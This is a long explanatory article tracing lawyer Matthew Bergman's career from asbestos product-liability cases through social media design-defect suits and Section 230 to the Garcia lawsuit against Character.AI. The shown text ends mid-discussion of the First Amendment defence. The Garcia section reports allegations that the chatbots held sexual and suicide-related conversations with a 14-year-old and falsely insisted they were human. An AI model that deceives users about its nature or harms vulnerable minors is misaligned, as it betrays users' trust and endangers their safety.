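# Matthew P. Bergman: from asbestos litigation to lawsuits against AI chatbot makers

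## Asbestos litigation in Seattle and law teaching, 1989 to 2021

Matthew P. Bergman is a Seattle lawyer who represents injured people in suits against companies. He spent about 25 years suing the makers and sellers of asbestos products and founded the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC) in 2021. He has since sued the chatbot companies Character.AI and OpenAI, along with Google, over harm that families attribute to chatbots. His career matters to AI law because he is asking courts to treat a chatbot as a product and apply the rules he learned in asbestos cases, which judges developed for machinery, drugs and insulation.

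The rules come from product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. A plaintiff can sue in negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care, or in strict liability, which holds the company responsible for a defective product however careful it was. In *Simonetta v. Viad Corp.*, an asbestos case that Bergman lost, Justice Johnson (2008) explained that courts examine the defendant's conduct in negligence claims, and the product and its users' reasonable expectations in strict liability claims. A design defect is a danger that the product's design creates in every unit. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the manufacturer did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about, and three of Bergman's asbestos cases in the Washington Supreme Court depended on such claims. In a mass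 tort, many people bring individual suits against the same defendants over the same product or conduct, and each plaintiff must prove his or her own injury.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post on it. It is the main reason Bergman's later suits challenge the design of online services rather than the posts on them.

### From defence work to plaintiffs' work

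Bergman earned a sociology degree from Reed College in 1986 and a law degree from Lewis & Clark Law School in 1989, both in Portland, Oregon. According to a Lewis & Clark alumni article, his choice of career goes back to a book by the trial lawyer Clarence Darrow, which he found at age 12 among the belongings of a grandfather who had practised law in Seattle. After law school, he spent two years researching and drafting opinions as a clerk to Judge Bobby R. Baldock of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver. He also published three law review articles in 1991, on Montesquieu, legal history and judicial dissent, none of which concerned product liability.

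Bergman's first job in practice, from 1991 to 1995, was as an associate at Heller Ehrman White & McAuliffe, a firm of some 500 lawyers. According to the faculty profile at Lewis & Clark Law School, Bergman defended companies accused of environmental violations and sued insurers on behalf of companies with environmental liabilities. Bergman also represented Indian tribes in fishing-rights cases and, without charge, farmworkers. Bergman's first trial was for farmworkers whose foreman had been extorting money from them in return for harvest work.

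Bergman first worked on asbestos for a defendant. The profile credits him with the "successful trial defense" of a major seafood company charged with breaking federal asbestos rules, and his CV names the company as Trident Seafoods. The success was partial. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that failing to notify officials before removing asbestos was a single violation, not a continuing one, which limited the penalty but did not eliminate it. A year later the same court allowed Trident its costs but not its attorney fees, because the government had not been unreasonable in bringing the case.

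Bergman changed sides in 1995 and began representing asbestos victims, but accounts differ on where he went first. According to a conference biography from HarrisMartin, a publisher of asbestos litigation news, he left Heller Ehrman that year to work with Brian Weinstein at Weinstein & Bergman. The CV lists a job in between, as an associate at the Law Office of James D. Burns in 1995 and 1996, and dates his time at Weinstein & Bergman from 1997 to 2000. The CV is probably right, because it gives dates for each post and a short conference biography could easily have left out a one-year job. He later founded his own firm, which the CV dates to 2001.

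### The steps of an asbestos case

An asbestos suit starts with a diagnosis and a work history. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, usually appears decades after the exposure, so the plaintiff has to reconstruct where the dust came from, often on job sites that have closed. Courts have had to decide how much a plaintiff can forget and still have a case. In *Montaney v. J-M Manufacturing* (2013), one of two dozen reported decisions on Bergman's CV, a retired water-district worker could not recall who had sold the asbestos-cement pipe he repaired. The court let the case continue because there was evidence that the defendant was one of several sellers supplying the district in those years. People who never worked with asbestos can also sue. Washington's Court of Appeals recognised in 2007 that an employer owes a duty to people in its workers' households. In 2017 it sided with a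 woman who had breathed in fibres while washing her husband's work clothes, after a trial judge had cut the jury's award of $3.5 million. Plaintiffs also need medical proof, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled against one of Bergman's clients because the expert opinions on causation rested on poorly supported assumptions.

Next the lawyer has to link the asbestos dust to a supplier that still exists. Marvin Leren, for example, spent 20 years at Z-Brick, a factory in Seattle's Ballard district that got asbestos from Benson Chemical. Benson no longer existed, so the claim depended on showing that Elementis Chemical was its legal successor. Taylor (2019), in *Court: Stepfather Still a Dad After Divorce*, reported that the appeals court agreed it was. The court also let Leren's former stepdaughter, whom Bergman represented at trial and on appeal, keep a $975,000 jury award. Elementis had contested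 the award because her mother and Leren had divorced.

A plaintiff normally files one suit against every solvent company with a plausible connection to the exposure. The Simonetta suit named more than a dozen companies. Some defendants settle, others win dismissal, and a few go before a jury.

An asbestos claimant cannot bring an ordinary suit against a bankrupt company and instead applies to a trust. The Washington Supreme Court described how this worked for Quigley, a maker of insulation cement, in *Rublee v. Carrier Corp.* (2018). Quigley filed for bankruptcy in 2004, after more than 160,000 people had sued it over asbestos. In 2013 a federal court approved a reorganisation plan under section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code, which allows a company to set up a trust to pay present and future asbestos claimants. In exchange, the court issued a "channeling injunction", an order that sends all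 asbestos claims against the company to the trust and forbids suits against the company itself. According to the Washington Court of Appeals, Quigley's parent, the drug company Pfizer, said its contribution to the trust was about $965 million.

Bergman also worked on this side of the system. While a company is in bankruptcy, a creditors' committee negotiates with it over how much money goes to the people it owes. The CV lists twelve proceedings in which the United States Trustee, the federal official who oversees bankruptcies, chose Bergman to represent asbestos claimants. The first eight, including Owens Corning, Halliburton and Kaiser Aluminum, came between 2000 and 2004, and the last was Owens-Illinois in 2020. Once a trust is running, an advisory committee of claimants' lawyers consults with its trustees on matters such as what proof a claimant must submit and what share of each claim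 the trust can afford to pay. Bankruptcy courts appointed Bergman to eight of these advisory committees. The posts give a lawyer influence over money that the lawyer's own clients may later claim, though the committees owe their duties to claimants as a group.

### How far liability reaches

With so many insulation makers in bankruptcy, plaintiffs' lawyers turned to employers, companies that made the equipment the asbestos covered, and companies whose names appeared on the bag. Five of Bergman's cases in the Washington Supreme Court tested how far liability extended to such defendants. All five reached the court on summary judgment, a ruling before trial that one side must win because there is no factual dispute for a jury to resolve. Plaintiffs who won in the Supreme Court therefore still had to prove their claims at trial.

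Joseph Simonetta served on the destroyer USS Saufley in 1958 and 1959 and maintained its evaporator, a machine that turns seawater into fresh water. To reach the machine he hacked off asbestos insulation with a hammer, and he later developed lung cancer. The maker had shipped the evaporator without insulation. The navy or a contractor then added insulation from another manufacturer, which Simonetta could not identify, so he sued Viad, the alleged successor to the evaporator's maker, for failing to warn him. Bergman, whom the opinion lists among Simonetta's lawyers, had won in the Court of Appeals by arguing that the maker knew its machine needed insulation and that maintenance would disturb it. The Supreme Court reversed. Johnson wrote that in negligence, the duty to warn falls only on companies in the hazardous product's "chain of distribution", meaning those that made, sold or supplied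 it. The court also rejected strict liability because Viad had neither sold the insulation nor controlled the navy's choice of it. The law imposes strict liability on companies that profit from a product because they are best placed to know its dangers and insure against them.

In *Braaten v. Saberhagen Holdings* (2008), issued the same day and again listing Bergman as counsel, the Washington Supreme Court extended the rule to replacement parts. Vernon Braaten, a navy pipefitter with mesothelioma, had scraped asbestos gaskets and packing out of pumps and valves. Some of that equipment had contained asbestos parts when new, so his claim looked stronger than Simonetta's. But Braaten had never worked on new pumps and could not tell how often others had replaced the parts. The court found that the defendants had no duty to warn about replacement parts they had neither sold nor specified, particularly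 because other materials would have worked.

In 2016, Oregon's Court of Appeals took a different view from the two 2008 rulings. In a case listed on Bergman's CV, it let a strict liability claim go forward where a manufacturer may have expected the replacement parts to contain asbestos. In Washington, a 2017 appeals ruling imposed a duty to warn on a manufacturer that had sent customers a letter about where its equipment might contain asbestos. The defence firm Foley & Mansfield (2017) read that ruling as narrowing the 2008 decisions.

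By then the Supreme Court had already limited them itself. Leo Macias was a tool keeper at Todd Shipyards in Seattle from 1978 to 2004, and his duties included cleaning other workers' respirators, sometimes hundreds of them in busy periods. He developed mesothelioma and sued the respirator makers, who argued, reasonably after *Simonetta*, that the asbestos was not theirs. Chief Justice Madsen (2012), in *Macias v. Saberhagen Holdings, Inc.*, accepted the plaintiffs' reply that the claim concerned the respirator itself. A pump works with or without asbestos insulation, but a respirator is designed to collect contaminants and a reusable one has to be cleaned, so the danger came from the product working as intended.

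The vote was 5 to 4. La Fetra (2012), in *Adverse Decision in Macias v. Saberhagen Holdings*, called the ruling a sharp departure from the earlier cases; La Fetra's organisation, the Pacific Legal Foundation, had filed a brief in *Simonetta*. Madsen's answer was that those cases had stated only a general rule with exceptions. The opinion covers only equipment designed to gather the hazard, which makes it a smaller change than La Fetra suggested. Bergman's part in *Macias* is less well documented than his part in the other four cases, because the court's opinion names no lawyers and the evidence is his CV, which lists *Macias* among his reported cases. Bergman makes a similar argument in his suits against online services, shifting the focus from harmful material that somebody else supplied to the way the defendant's own product works.

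Bergman is listed first among Vernon Rublee's lawyers in *Rublee v. Carrier Corp.* (2018), a Washington Supreme Court case about who counts as a product's maker. Rublee, a machinist at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard from 1966 to 1980, worked around insulation cement that Quigley manufactured. After Pfizer bought Quigley in 1968, Pfizer's name went on the bags. The injunction protecting the Quigley trust barred suits based on Pfizer's ownership of Quigley, but a federal appeals court had ruled that it did not bar suits based on Pfizer's name and logo. The Washington Supreme Court adopted the "apparent manufacturer" doctrine, under which a company that puts out another's goods as its own is liable as if it had made them. The justices disagreed about whose impression mattered. The Court of Appeals had considered what the shipyard's purchasing agents would have understood, and they presumably knew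 whom they were buying from. The Supreme Court majority instead considered what an ordinary, reasonable consumer would have understood.

Justice Yu objected in her dissent in *Rublee v. Carrier Corp.* that the majority was stretching an archaic doctrine to get around a trust that already existed to pay such claims. That is a fair point about the trust's purpose, although the federal ruling had left this route open six years earlier. Pfizer could also argue to a jury that the bags identified Quigley as the manufacturer and Pfizer as its parent. Bergman's CV summarises the decision as if the court had found Pfizer liable, but the court held only that a jury could reasonably decide either way.

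*Walston v. Boeing* was a claim against an employer rather than a product liability case. In January 1985, maintenance workers in protective "moon suits" rewrapped flaking asbestos pipe insulation above the hammer shop at a Boeing plant in Seattle. Gary Walston and his colleagues kept working below in ordinary clothes as the dust fell. When they asked to move, a supervisor told them to go back to work but to avoid standing directly underneath. Walston learned in 2010 that he had mesothelioma. The Washington Court of Appeals opinion, *Walston v. Boeing Co.* (2013), lists Bergman first among Walston's lawyers.

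The obstacle was workers' compensation law. Since 1911 Washington has compensated injured workers regardless of fault, and in return has shielded employers from lawsuits unless they injure someone with "deliberate intention". A 1995 precedent defined that as actual knowledge that an injury was certain to occur and wilful disregard of that knowledge. Boeing did not deny knowing that asbestos was dangerous, but Walston's own experts conceded that no exposure is certain to cause disease. In *Walston v. Boeing Co.*, Justice Owens (2014) therefore concluded that Boeing had known only of a risk, which did not meet that standard. Four dissenting justices argued that on this reading no worker with a slow-developing disease could ever sue.

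Eleven years later, the court adopted the dissenters' view. In *Cockrum v. C.H. Murphy/Clark-Ullman, Inc.*, Justice Montoya-Lewis (2025) found the facts of an Alcoa worker's case materially indistinguishable from Walston's and overruled the 2014 decision as incorrect and harmful. For diseases that take years to appear, "virtual certainty" of injury is now enough. The vote was 7 to 2, Legal Newsline reported, and Madsen argued in dissent that any broadening of the exception should be left to the legislature. The ruling did not change the outcome for Bergman's client in *Walston*.

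### The firm and the classroom

The published figures for Bergman's asbestos practice rise from one profile to the next, and none is individually dated. Lewis & Clark Law School lists more than 750 mesothelioma clients in Washington and Oregon and more than $700 million recovered by the firm. The CV, which includes Bergman's 2023 article on Section 230, lists more than 850 clients across four states and over $900 million. The biography printed above the CV claims over $1 billion from more than 1,200 product liability cases. Some of the increase must reflect new cases, but the totals also count different things, since the largest is not restricted to mesothelioma or to the firm. None separates settlements from verdicts.

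The firm was called Bergman & Frockt in 2008 and Bergman Draper Oslund in 2018. FindLaw's *Erica Bergmann*, a directory entry for one of the firm's partners, last updated in March 2026, gives its name as Oslund Udo Little, "formerly known as Bergman Oslund Udo Little". Bergman's CV still lists him as a founding partner from 2001 to the present, but under a name the firm has since changed twice. The *Super Lawyers* directory listing beside Taylor's article lists him only at SMVLC. He has most likely stopped practising at the asbestos firm, though none of these listings gives a departure date.

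Bergman began teaching before he turned to suing technology companies. He has been a part-time adjunct at Lewis & Clark Law School since 2018, though SMVLC's biography calls him a professor there. The school lists one course, "Litigation Strategies and the Art of War", for spring 2019 and the autumns of 2020, 2022 and 2023. Bergman designed the course, which applies classical strategic doctrine and the history of particular battles to present-day litigation.

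## Founding the Social Media Victims Law Center, 2021 to 2024

Bergman had never handled an internet case when he founded SMVLC in late 2021. Pirate Wires, an online technology publication, traces his change of direction to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents that September. Facebook had commissioned studies suggesting that its apps were bad for teenagers' mental health, especially girls', and the documents appeared to show that it kept putting engagement ahead of safety.

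"This was the Sumner Simpson Papers all over again," Bergman told an interviewer. The papers, an asbestos executive's correspondence, had given plaintiffs' lawyers proof that the industry hid medical evidence about its products. The comparison is stronger on what the companies knew than on whether their products caused harm. A company's own research is direct evidence of what it knew, which matters in a failure-to-warn claim. But a mesothelioma diagnosis by itself points strongly to asbestos, while depression and eating disorders have many causes, so each family would still have to prove that an app had made its child ill.

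Lewis & Clark Law School also credits brainstorming sessions with Robert Klonoff, a professor there, and the US Surgeon General's advisory on youth mental health. The advisory came out in December 2021, so Haugen's disclosures were probably the main trigger. The advisory was also more cautious than Bergman later made it sound. In *Assaulting the Citadel of Section 230 Immunity* (2023), he wrote that it warned of a crisis caused partly by overuse of social media. But the passage he quotes in a footnote says that the effect of technology "almost certainly varies from person to person" and that some online activities probably harm some young people, even if technology does no harm on average.

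### The first suits

The first complaints followed in January 2022, and Bergman's article lists several. One, filed in Oregon, concerned a 15-year-old girl with an eating disorder and repeated psychiatric admissions. Another, filed in California two days later, concerned an 11-year-old girl who had died by suicide. It alleged that she became addicted to social media at nine and suffered sexual exploitation and bullying online. *Smith v. TikTok* followed in June, over the deaths of two children, aged eight and nine, who had watched videos of a dangerous "challenge". It became the lead case in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023).

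The complaints alleged design defects and failure to warn, and the plaintiffs disclaimed any claim based on a platform's role as publisher of other people's posts. Bergman represents Kathleen and Jeff Spence, teachers on Long Island who sued Meta in June 2022 over their daughter Alexis's eating disorder and depression. According to the Lewis & Clark profile, Alexis got around parental controls to join Instagram at 11, and a search for fitness routines led her to material promoting eating disorders. Other people had posted that material, which was in tension with the disclaimer, but the family argued that Instagram's design had let her in and kept steering her towards it.

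More than 100 such suits were pending when Bergman's article appeared in January 2023. By then, courts had set up coordinated proceedings, which group similar suits before one judge. A federal panel had sent the federal cases to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in northern California, and the state's own courts had sent about 30 cases from six counties to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles.

### The argument of "Assaulting the Citadel"

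Bergman adapted his title from a 1960 article by William Prosser, a scholar who championed strict liability. Prosser's "citadel" was privity, the rule that an injured person could sue a manufacturer only if the two had a contract. Bergman starts with *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an 1842 English case in which a defective mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. The driver lost because he had no contract with the supplier. One judge feared that if he won, "there is no point at which such actions would stop". Bergman reads the decision as protecting young industries from the cost of the injuries they caused.

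American courts began to abandon privity in 1916, in the case of a man injured when a wooden wheel on his Buick gave way. He had bought the car from a dealer, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Buick owed a duty of care to anyone it could expect to use the car. Injured people still had to prove carelessness, which was difficult when all the evidence was inside the factory. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of California proposed dropping that requirement, in the case of a waitress hurt by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He reasoned that the manufacturer could anticipate hazards better than the public, insure against them, and spread the cost across its customers. New Jersey's highest court adopted strict liability in 1960, California's did so in 1963, and most states followed. Bergman says goods became much safer as a result, though he supports this with economic theory rather than accident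 figures.

The article then compares Section 230 to the privity rule, and *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) to *Winterbottom*. An anonymous user had posted fake advertisements in Zeran's name for merchandise mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to take the posts down. The federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts, because a duty to investigate every complaint would push services into removing lawful speech. Bergman sees this reasoning as a return of the old fear of endless liability. He also cites Justice Clarence Thomas, who objected in 2020 that courts had stretched the statute to block claims about "alleged product design flaws".

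Bergman therefore proposes suing companies over the design of their apps. If a company's duty comes from having made a product, a court can enforce it without treating the company as a publisher. To show that apps are products, he points out that the companies call them products and that commercial law already treats mass-market software as goods.

The analogy is imperfect because judges created the privity rule and could abandon it, whereas Congress enacted Section 230. Bergman answers that judges also created the broad immunity, by reading far more into the statute than its words contain.

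Suppose a feature earns a platform $2 per user but causes one $1 million injury for every 100,000 users, or $10 of harm per user. The company would keep the feature if it never had to pay for the injuries, but paying for them would mean losing $8 per user, so it would drop the feature without waiting for a regulator to notice the problem. This works only if courts hold companies liable for roughly the harm they cause. If only one injured family in ten sued and won, the company would pay $1 per user and keep the feature. If juries blamed the feature for illnesses with other causes, the company might drop something harmless.

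### *Lemmon v. Snap*

The article's most important precedent is a case that an Atlanta firm, Bondurant Mixson & Elmore, won months before SMVLC existed. In 2017 three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin after driving at more than 100 miles per hour. Shortly before, one of them had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users display their speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them. According to the parents of two of the men, many users believed that recording 100 miles per hour would earn a reward. The parents alleged that the company, Snap, knew or should have known about this belief from news articles, a petition and at least three earlier accidents. A trial judge dismissed their suit under Section 230.

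In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. Writing for the court, Judge Wardlaw found that Section 230 did not apply because the parents' claim neither treated Snap as a publisher nor relied on what other people had posted. A manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from a publisher's duties, and Snap could have met it without altering any user's posts. Snap had also built the filter and the reward system itself.

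The opinion's limits matter for Bergman's clients. Wardlaw noted that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing their sons other users' speeding videos. The court also left open whether the parents had adequately alleged that the filter caused the crash. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, law professor Goldman (2021) concluded that Section 230 probably still applied whenever an alleged defect resulted in content from other users, and expected this to cover most lawsuits. On that reading, *Lemmon* helps a family who complain that Instagram never checked their child's age much more than a family who complain about what Instagram then showed the child.

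### Earlier design suits

The New York lawyer Carrie Goldberg used the approach before Bergman. In 2017 she sued the dating app Grindr on behalf of Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend had impersonated him there and sent strangers to his home and workplace. Duffield (2021), in *Circumventing Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that more than a thousand men responded to the fake profile. Herrick's lawyers argued that Grindr was defective because it lacked common safety software, and that the company had failed to warn users that stalkers could exploit it. Bergman would bring the same kinds of claim five years later. A federal appeals court rejected Herrick's claims in 2019. It reasoned that the missing safety features mattered only because they would have made it harder for the former boyfriend to post, so the claim was really about his posts. The US Supreme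 Court declined to hear the case.

The daughter of a woman killed in a 2012 shooting in Wisconsin brought a similar suit against Armslist, a website for gun advertisements. She argued that the site's design encouraged illegal sales, including by letting buyers search for private sellers, who did not have to run background checks. An appeals court let the suit go ahead in 2018, but the state's supreme court dismissed it a year later.

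Bergman does not mention Herrick's case in his article. He describes *Maynard v. Snapchat*, a 2018 Georgia ruling that also concerned the Speed Filter, as the first to separate product liability claims from Section 230 immunity. *Maynard* can fairly be called the first success, but Herrick had tried earlier. Scholars had also raised the issue before Bergman. In *Rebooting Internet Immunity*, Dickinson (2021) had already complained that online companies were escaping claims over defective design, and Bergman himself cites a 2020 article by Allison Zakon that proposed applying product liability to addictive social media algorithms.

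Bergman added a mass tort practice and claims of a different kind of injury. Goldberg had one client, and a court could treat an identifiable wrongdoer's posts as the real cause of the harm. Bergman's clients alleged that the apps themselves had made children compulsive users, and there were enough clients for courts to organise the litigation on the scale of an asbestos docket.

### The two rulings of 2023

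The companies moved to dismiss the suits, arguing that the facts alleged, even if true, would not entitle the plaintiffs to win. Bergman had expected help from the Supreme Court, which was considering *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. His article described the justices as "poised" to narrow Section 230. They decided the case in 2023 without ruling on the law's scope, which left that question to the two trial judges.

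Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled first, in October 2023. She held that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law and dismissed 11 of the 13 claims. She allowed a general negligence claim against all the companies and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks. She found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred these claims, because the families had adequately alleged that design features had harmed them. Kuhl called that point critical but recognized that the effects of design could be hard to separate from those of content. For example, the complaint blamed eating disorders on both the design of the apps and the "thinspiration" posts that users found there.

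Most of Bergman's theory therefore survived in state court as a negligence claim. The families could still sue over design, but they now had to prove that the companies had been careless. In the invented example, the company would owe $10 per user under strict liability however careful it had been, but under negligence a jury would first have to find that keeping the feature was unreasonable. Internal research of the kind Haugen leaked makes that easier to prove. Kuhl has stood by the decision. When Meta raised Section 230 again in the case of a plaintiff known as K.G.M., the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2026) replied that Meta was rearguing questions the court had already decided.

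Judge Gonzalez Rogers reasoned differently a month later in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She criticised both sides for an "all or nothing" approach and examined the alleged defects one by one. She let claims proceed over weak age checks, poor parental controls, missing tools for limiting one's own screen time, appearance-altering filters and obstacles to deleting an account. The plaintiffs alleged, for instance, that Facebook turned away a child who entered an age under 13, then let the same child fill in the form again with an earlier birth date. They also alleged that deleting an account took about seven buttons and a 30-day wait.

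Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, algorithms that choose posts to keep users engaged, and features that recommend children's accounts to adults. The First Amendment barred some claims about the timing of notifications. Gonzalez Rogers also dismissed claims that the companies had a general duty to stop predators, though she allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

Strict liability thus survived in federal court, but for fewer features, and the excluded ones were important. Bergman's article treats the recommendation algorithm as central to both the companies' business and the harm to children. JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms' effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023) quoted Bergman asking how a company could get away with a product that "directs this dangerous content to kids", which was close to the claim the judge had just excluded.

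Both groups of cases could now move to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Bergman told Lewis & Clark that until then "just getting past the pleading stage was a challenge". Appeals could still overturn the rulings. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, disagreed "vigorously" with both and doubted that they would last.

### Objections to the suits

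Duffield had set out the main objection in January 2021, before Bergman's firm existed. Duffield argued that platforms are neutral tools, and that a hammer's maker is not responsible for an assault with a hammer. On this view, suits over design are really suits over what users said, and if they succeed, judges and juries will redesign online services one feature at a time. Duffield's best example is Herrick's demand that Grindr block virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, because they help banned users return. But gay men in countries that censor the app need the same networks to reach it. Cato has not changed its position, and Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, calls Section 230 a cornerstone of online speech.

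Wardlaw answered part of this in *Lemmon* in May 2021, a little over three months after Duffield's paper, writing that companies had never had absolute immunity for neutral tools and that they remain liable when the claim does not depend on what users post. Bergman's article adds that product liability will not "throttle free speech" and only requires platforms to weigh risks against benefits, as other manufacturers do. Neither reply resolves the trade-off in the Grindr example. Even age checks, which Gonzalez Rogers treated as a matter of product design, can take away some adults' anonymity and shut out people without identity documents.

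The objection is strongest against suits about recommendations, and even some critics who accept design claims in principle raise it. Public Knowledge's *Lawsuit Seeking Social Media Accountability for Buffalo Shooter Misses the Mark* supports holding platforms responsible for harmful design but warns against repackaging complaints about content as product claims. It concerns litigation in which Bergman represents survivors of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo.

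A cruder criticism came from an anonymous source at Meta, who told Pirate Wires that Bergman was an "ambulance chaser" running a "class action lawsuit factory masquerading as an advocacy group". SMVLC's clients sue individually, whereas in a class action a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. "Factory" is more accurate, since SMVLC represents thousands of families, and plaintiffs in the state cases adopt a shared complaint of about 300 pages and add a short form about themselves. But courts handle most mass torts this way, and the number of suits doesn't show whether the allegations are true. SMVLC is a law firm, though the name "Law Center" may well suggest a charity to some readers.

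Bergman's stated aim for Section 230 is milder than his article's title. "It's not necessary to repeal Section 230," he told Lewis & Clark Law School. He said courts need only interpret it according to its purposes, which he says included helping parents protect their children. But Congress listed several purposes, and one of them, keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", fits Duffield's argument better. Bergman has a stronger argument from the statute's wording, because it covers only information that others provide, and a missing age check is not information.

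## Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Megan Garcia was SMVLC's first client in a chatbot case. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. That May, before going to SMVLC, she contacted another lawyer, Meetali Jain, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). Jain runs Tech Justice Law, then called the Tech Justice Law Project, which brings lawsuits over harm from technology. In October 2024 it and SMVLC filed Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, in federal court in Orlando. The suit also named the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent, Alphabet. Tech Justice Law Project's announcement, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, lists both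 organisations as Garcia's lawyers and the non-profit Center for Humane Technology as their expert consultant. SMVLC had nearly three years of experience with product liability claims against social media companies.

Bergman described the chatbot much as he had described Instagram. He said in the announcement that the developers had intentionally marketed a harmful product to children and had refused "to provide even basic protections against misuse and abuse".

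### The alleged defects and Google's part

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), her order on the companies' motions to dismiss. Character.AI lets people message chatbots called Characters, which imitate celebrities, fictional people or professionals such as therapists. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his troubles.

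Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual, and in some the Characters made remarks about suicide. But Garcia's lawyers also listed faults in the app itself. It did not verify users' ages and gave them no way to report a problem or exclude indecent material. Its Characters imitated human habits by stammering in text and displaying the dots that show someone is typing, and they often insisted, when asked, that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

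The claims against Google rested on the history of the technology. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked there on LaMDA, an early chatbot model, and in 2021 Google refused to let them release it, citing company policies on safety and fairness. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into such a system's words. The two engineers left that November to found Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing and specialised chips, and in August 2024 it agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to the model and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that Google had in effect let a start-up take a risk that Google would not take under its own name.

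### From Section 230 to the First Amendment

Chatbot cases avoid the main obstacle in Bergman's social media cases, Section 230, because that law covers only what other people post and Character.AI's own model writes its replies. The company might still have argued that users provide the content of the Characters they create, since they write the name and description. Garcia argued that even these Characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. The defendants relied mainly on other arguments, and Conway's order does not discuss Section 230.

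The defendants' main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the power of courts as well as legislatures to penalise speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Courts have rejected claims that blamed video games, films and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for what their audiences did.

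Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words and said less about any right of its own to publish them. Goldman saw a tactical reason for this, since a company that calls itself the publisher of a chatbot's output strengthens its free-speech defence but may be liable for that output in a defamation suit. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman also thought the defendants had given up some of their best arguments this way. Relying on users' rights was awkward in this case because the user was a child who had allegedly become addicted to the chatbot.

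### The order of May 2025

Conway signed her order on 20 May 2025. Because she was ruling on motions to dismiss, she took Garcia's allegations as true and heard no evidence on whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

The judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff or occur in the plaintiff's presence. Garcia had not known what her son was doing on the app. She voluntarily dropped Alphabet from the case. Her claims for strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment went forward.

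Negligence was hard to establish because a defendant in Florida ordinarily has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company's control over its app also created a duty, but Conway found that they had cited no authority for this. She allowed the claim under a more general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew of the risks before they released the app.

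The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not shown that she usually read warnings or restricted her son's use of technology. Conway knew of no rule requiring Garcia to show this, and found it sufficient that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers.

#### In what sense the app is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and the defendants said that Character.AI was a service. Florida's courts have never defined "product" for this purpose. The legal guide they follow gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair, and courts elsewhere generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products. Conway drew on a Florida trial court's decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the app distracted the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because the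 claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed.

Conway applied the same division to Character.AI, holding that it is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app, but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". The missing age check clearly belongs in the first category. Conway reasoned that the sexual conversations, though they look like expression, "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

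That last step greatly favours plaintiffs. If a design fault that led to the words is enough, a lawyer can turn most complaints about words into complaints about design. The court that rejected Matthew Herrick's suit against Grindr in 2019 reasoned in nearly the opposite direction, treating a complaint about missing safety features as a complaint about posts, although that was a Section 230 case and Conway was deciding a different question.

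Goldman calls the distinction illusory, since nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does. The human mannerisms support his point, because a stammer typed by a chatbot is both a design choice and part of the text. His objection is weaker against the age check, which contains no message. Goldman answered that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites, so his answer no longer holds for every site, although a general-purpose chatbot is a different case.

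#### Why the judge would not yet call the output speech

Conway considered the First Amendment defence in two steps. On the first, she agreed with the company that it could assert its users' rights, much as a court had once allowed a beer seller to challenge a law on behalf of the young men who could not buy its beer.

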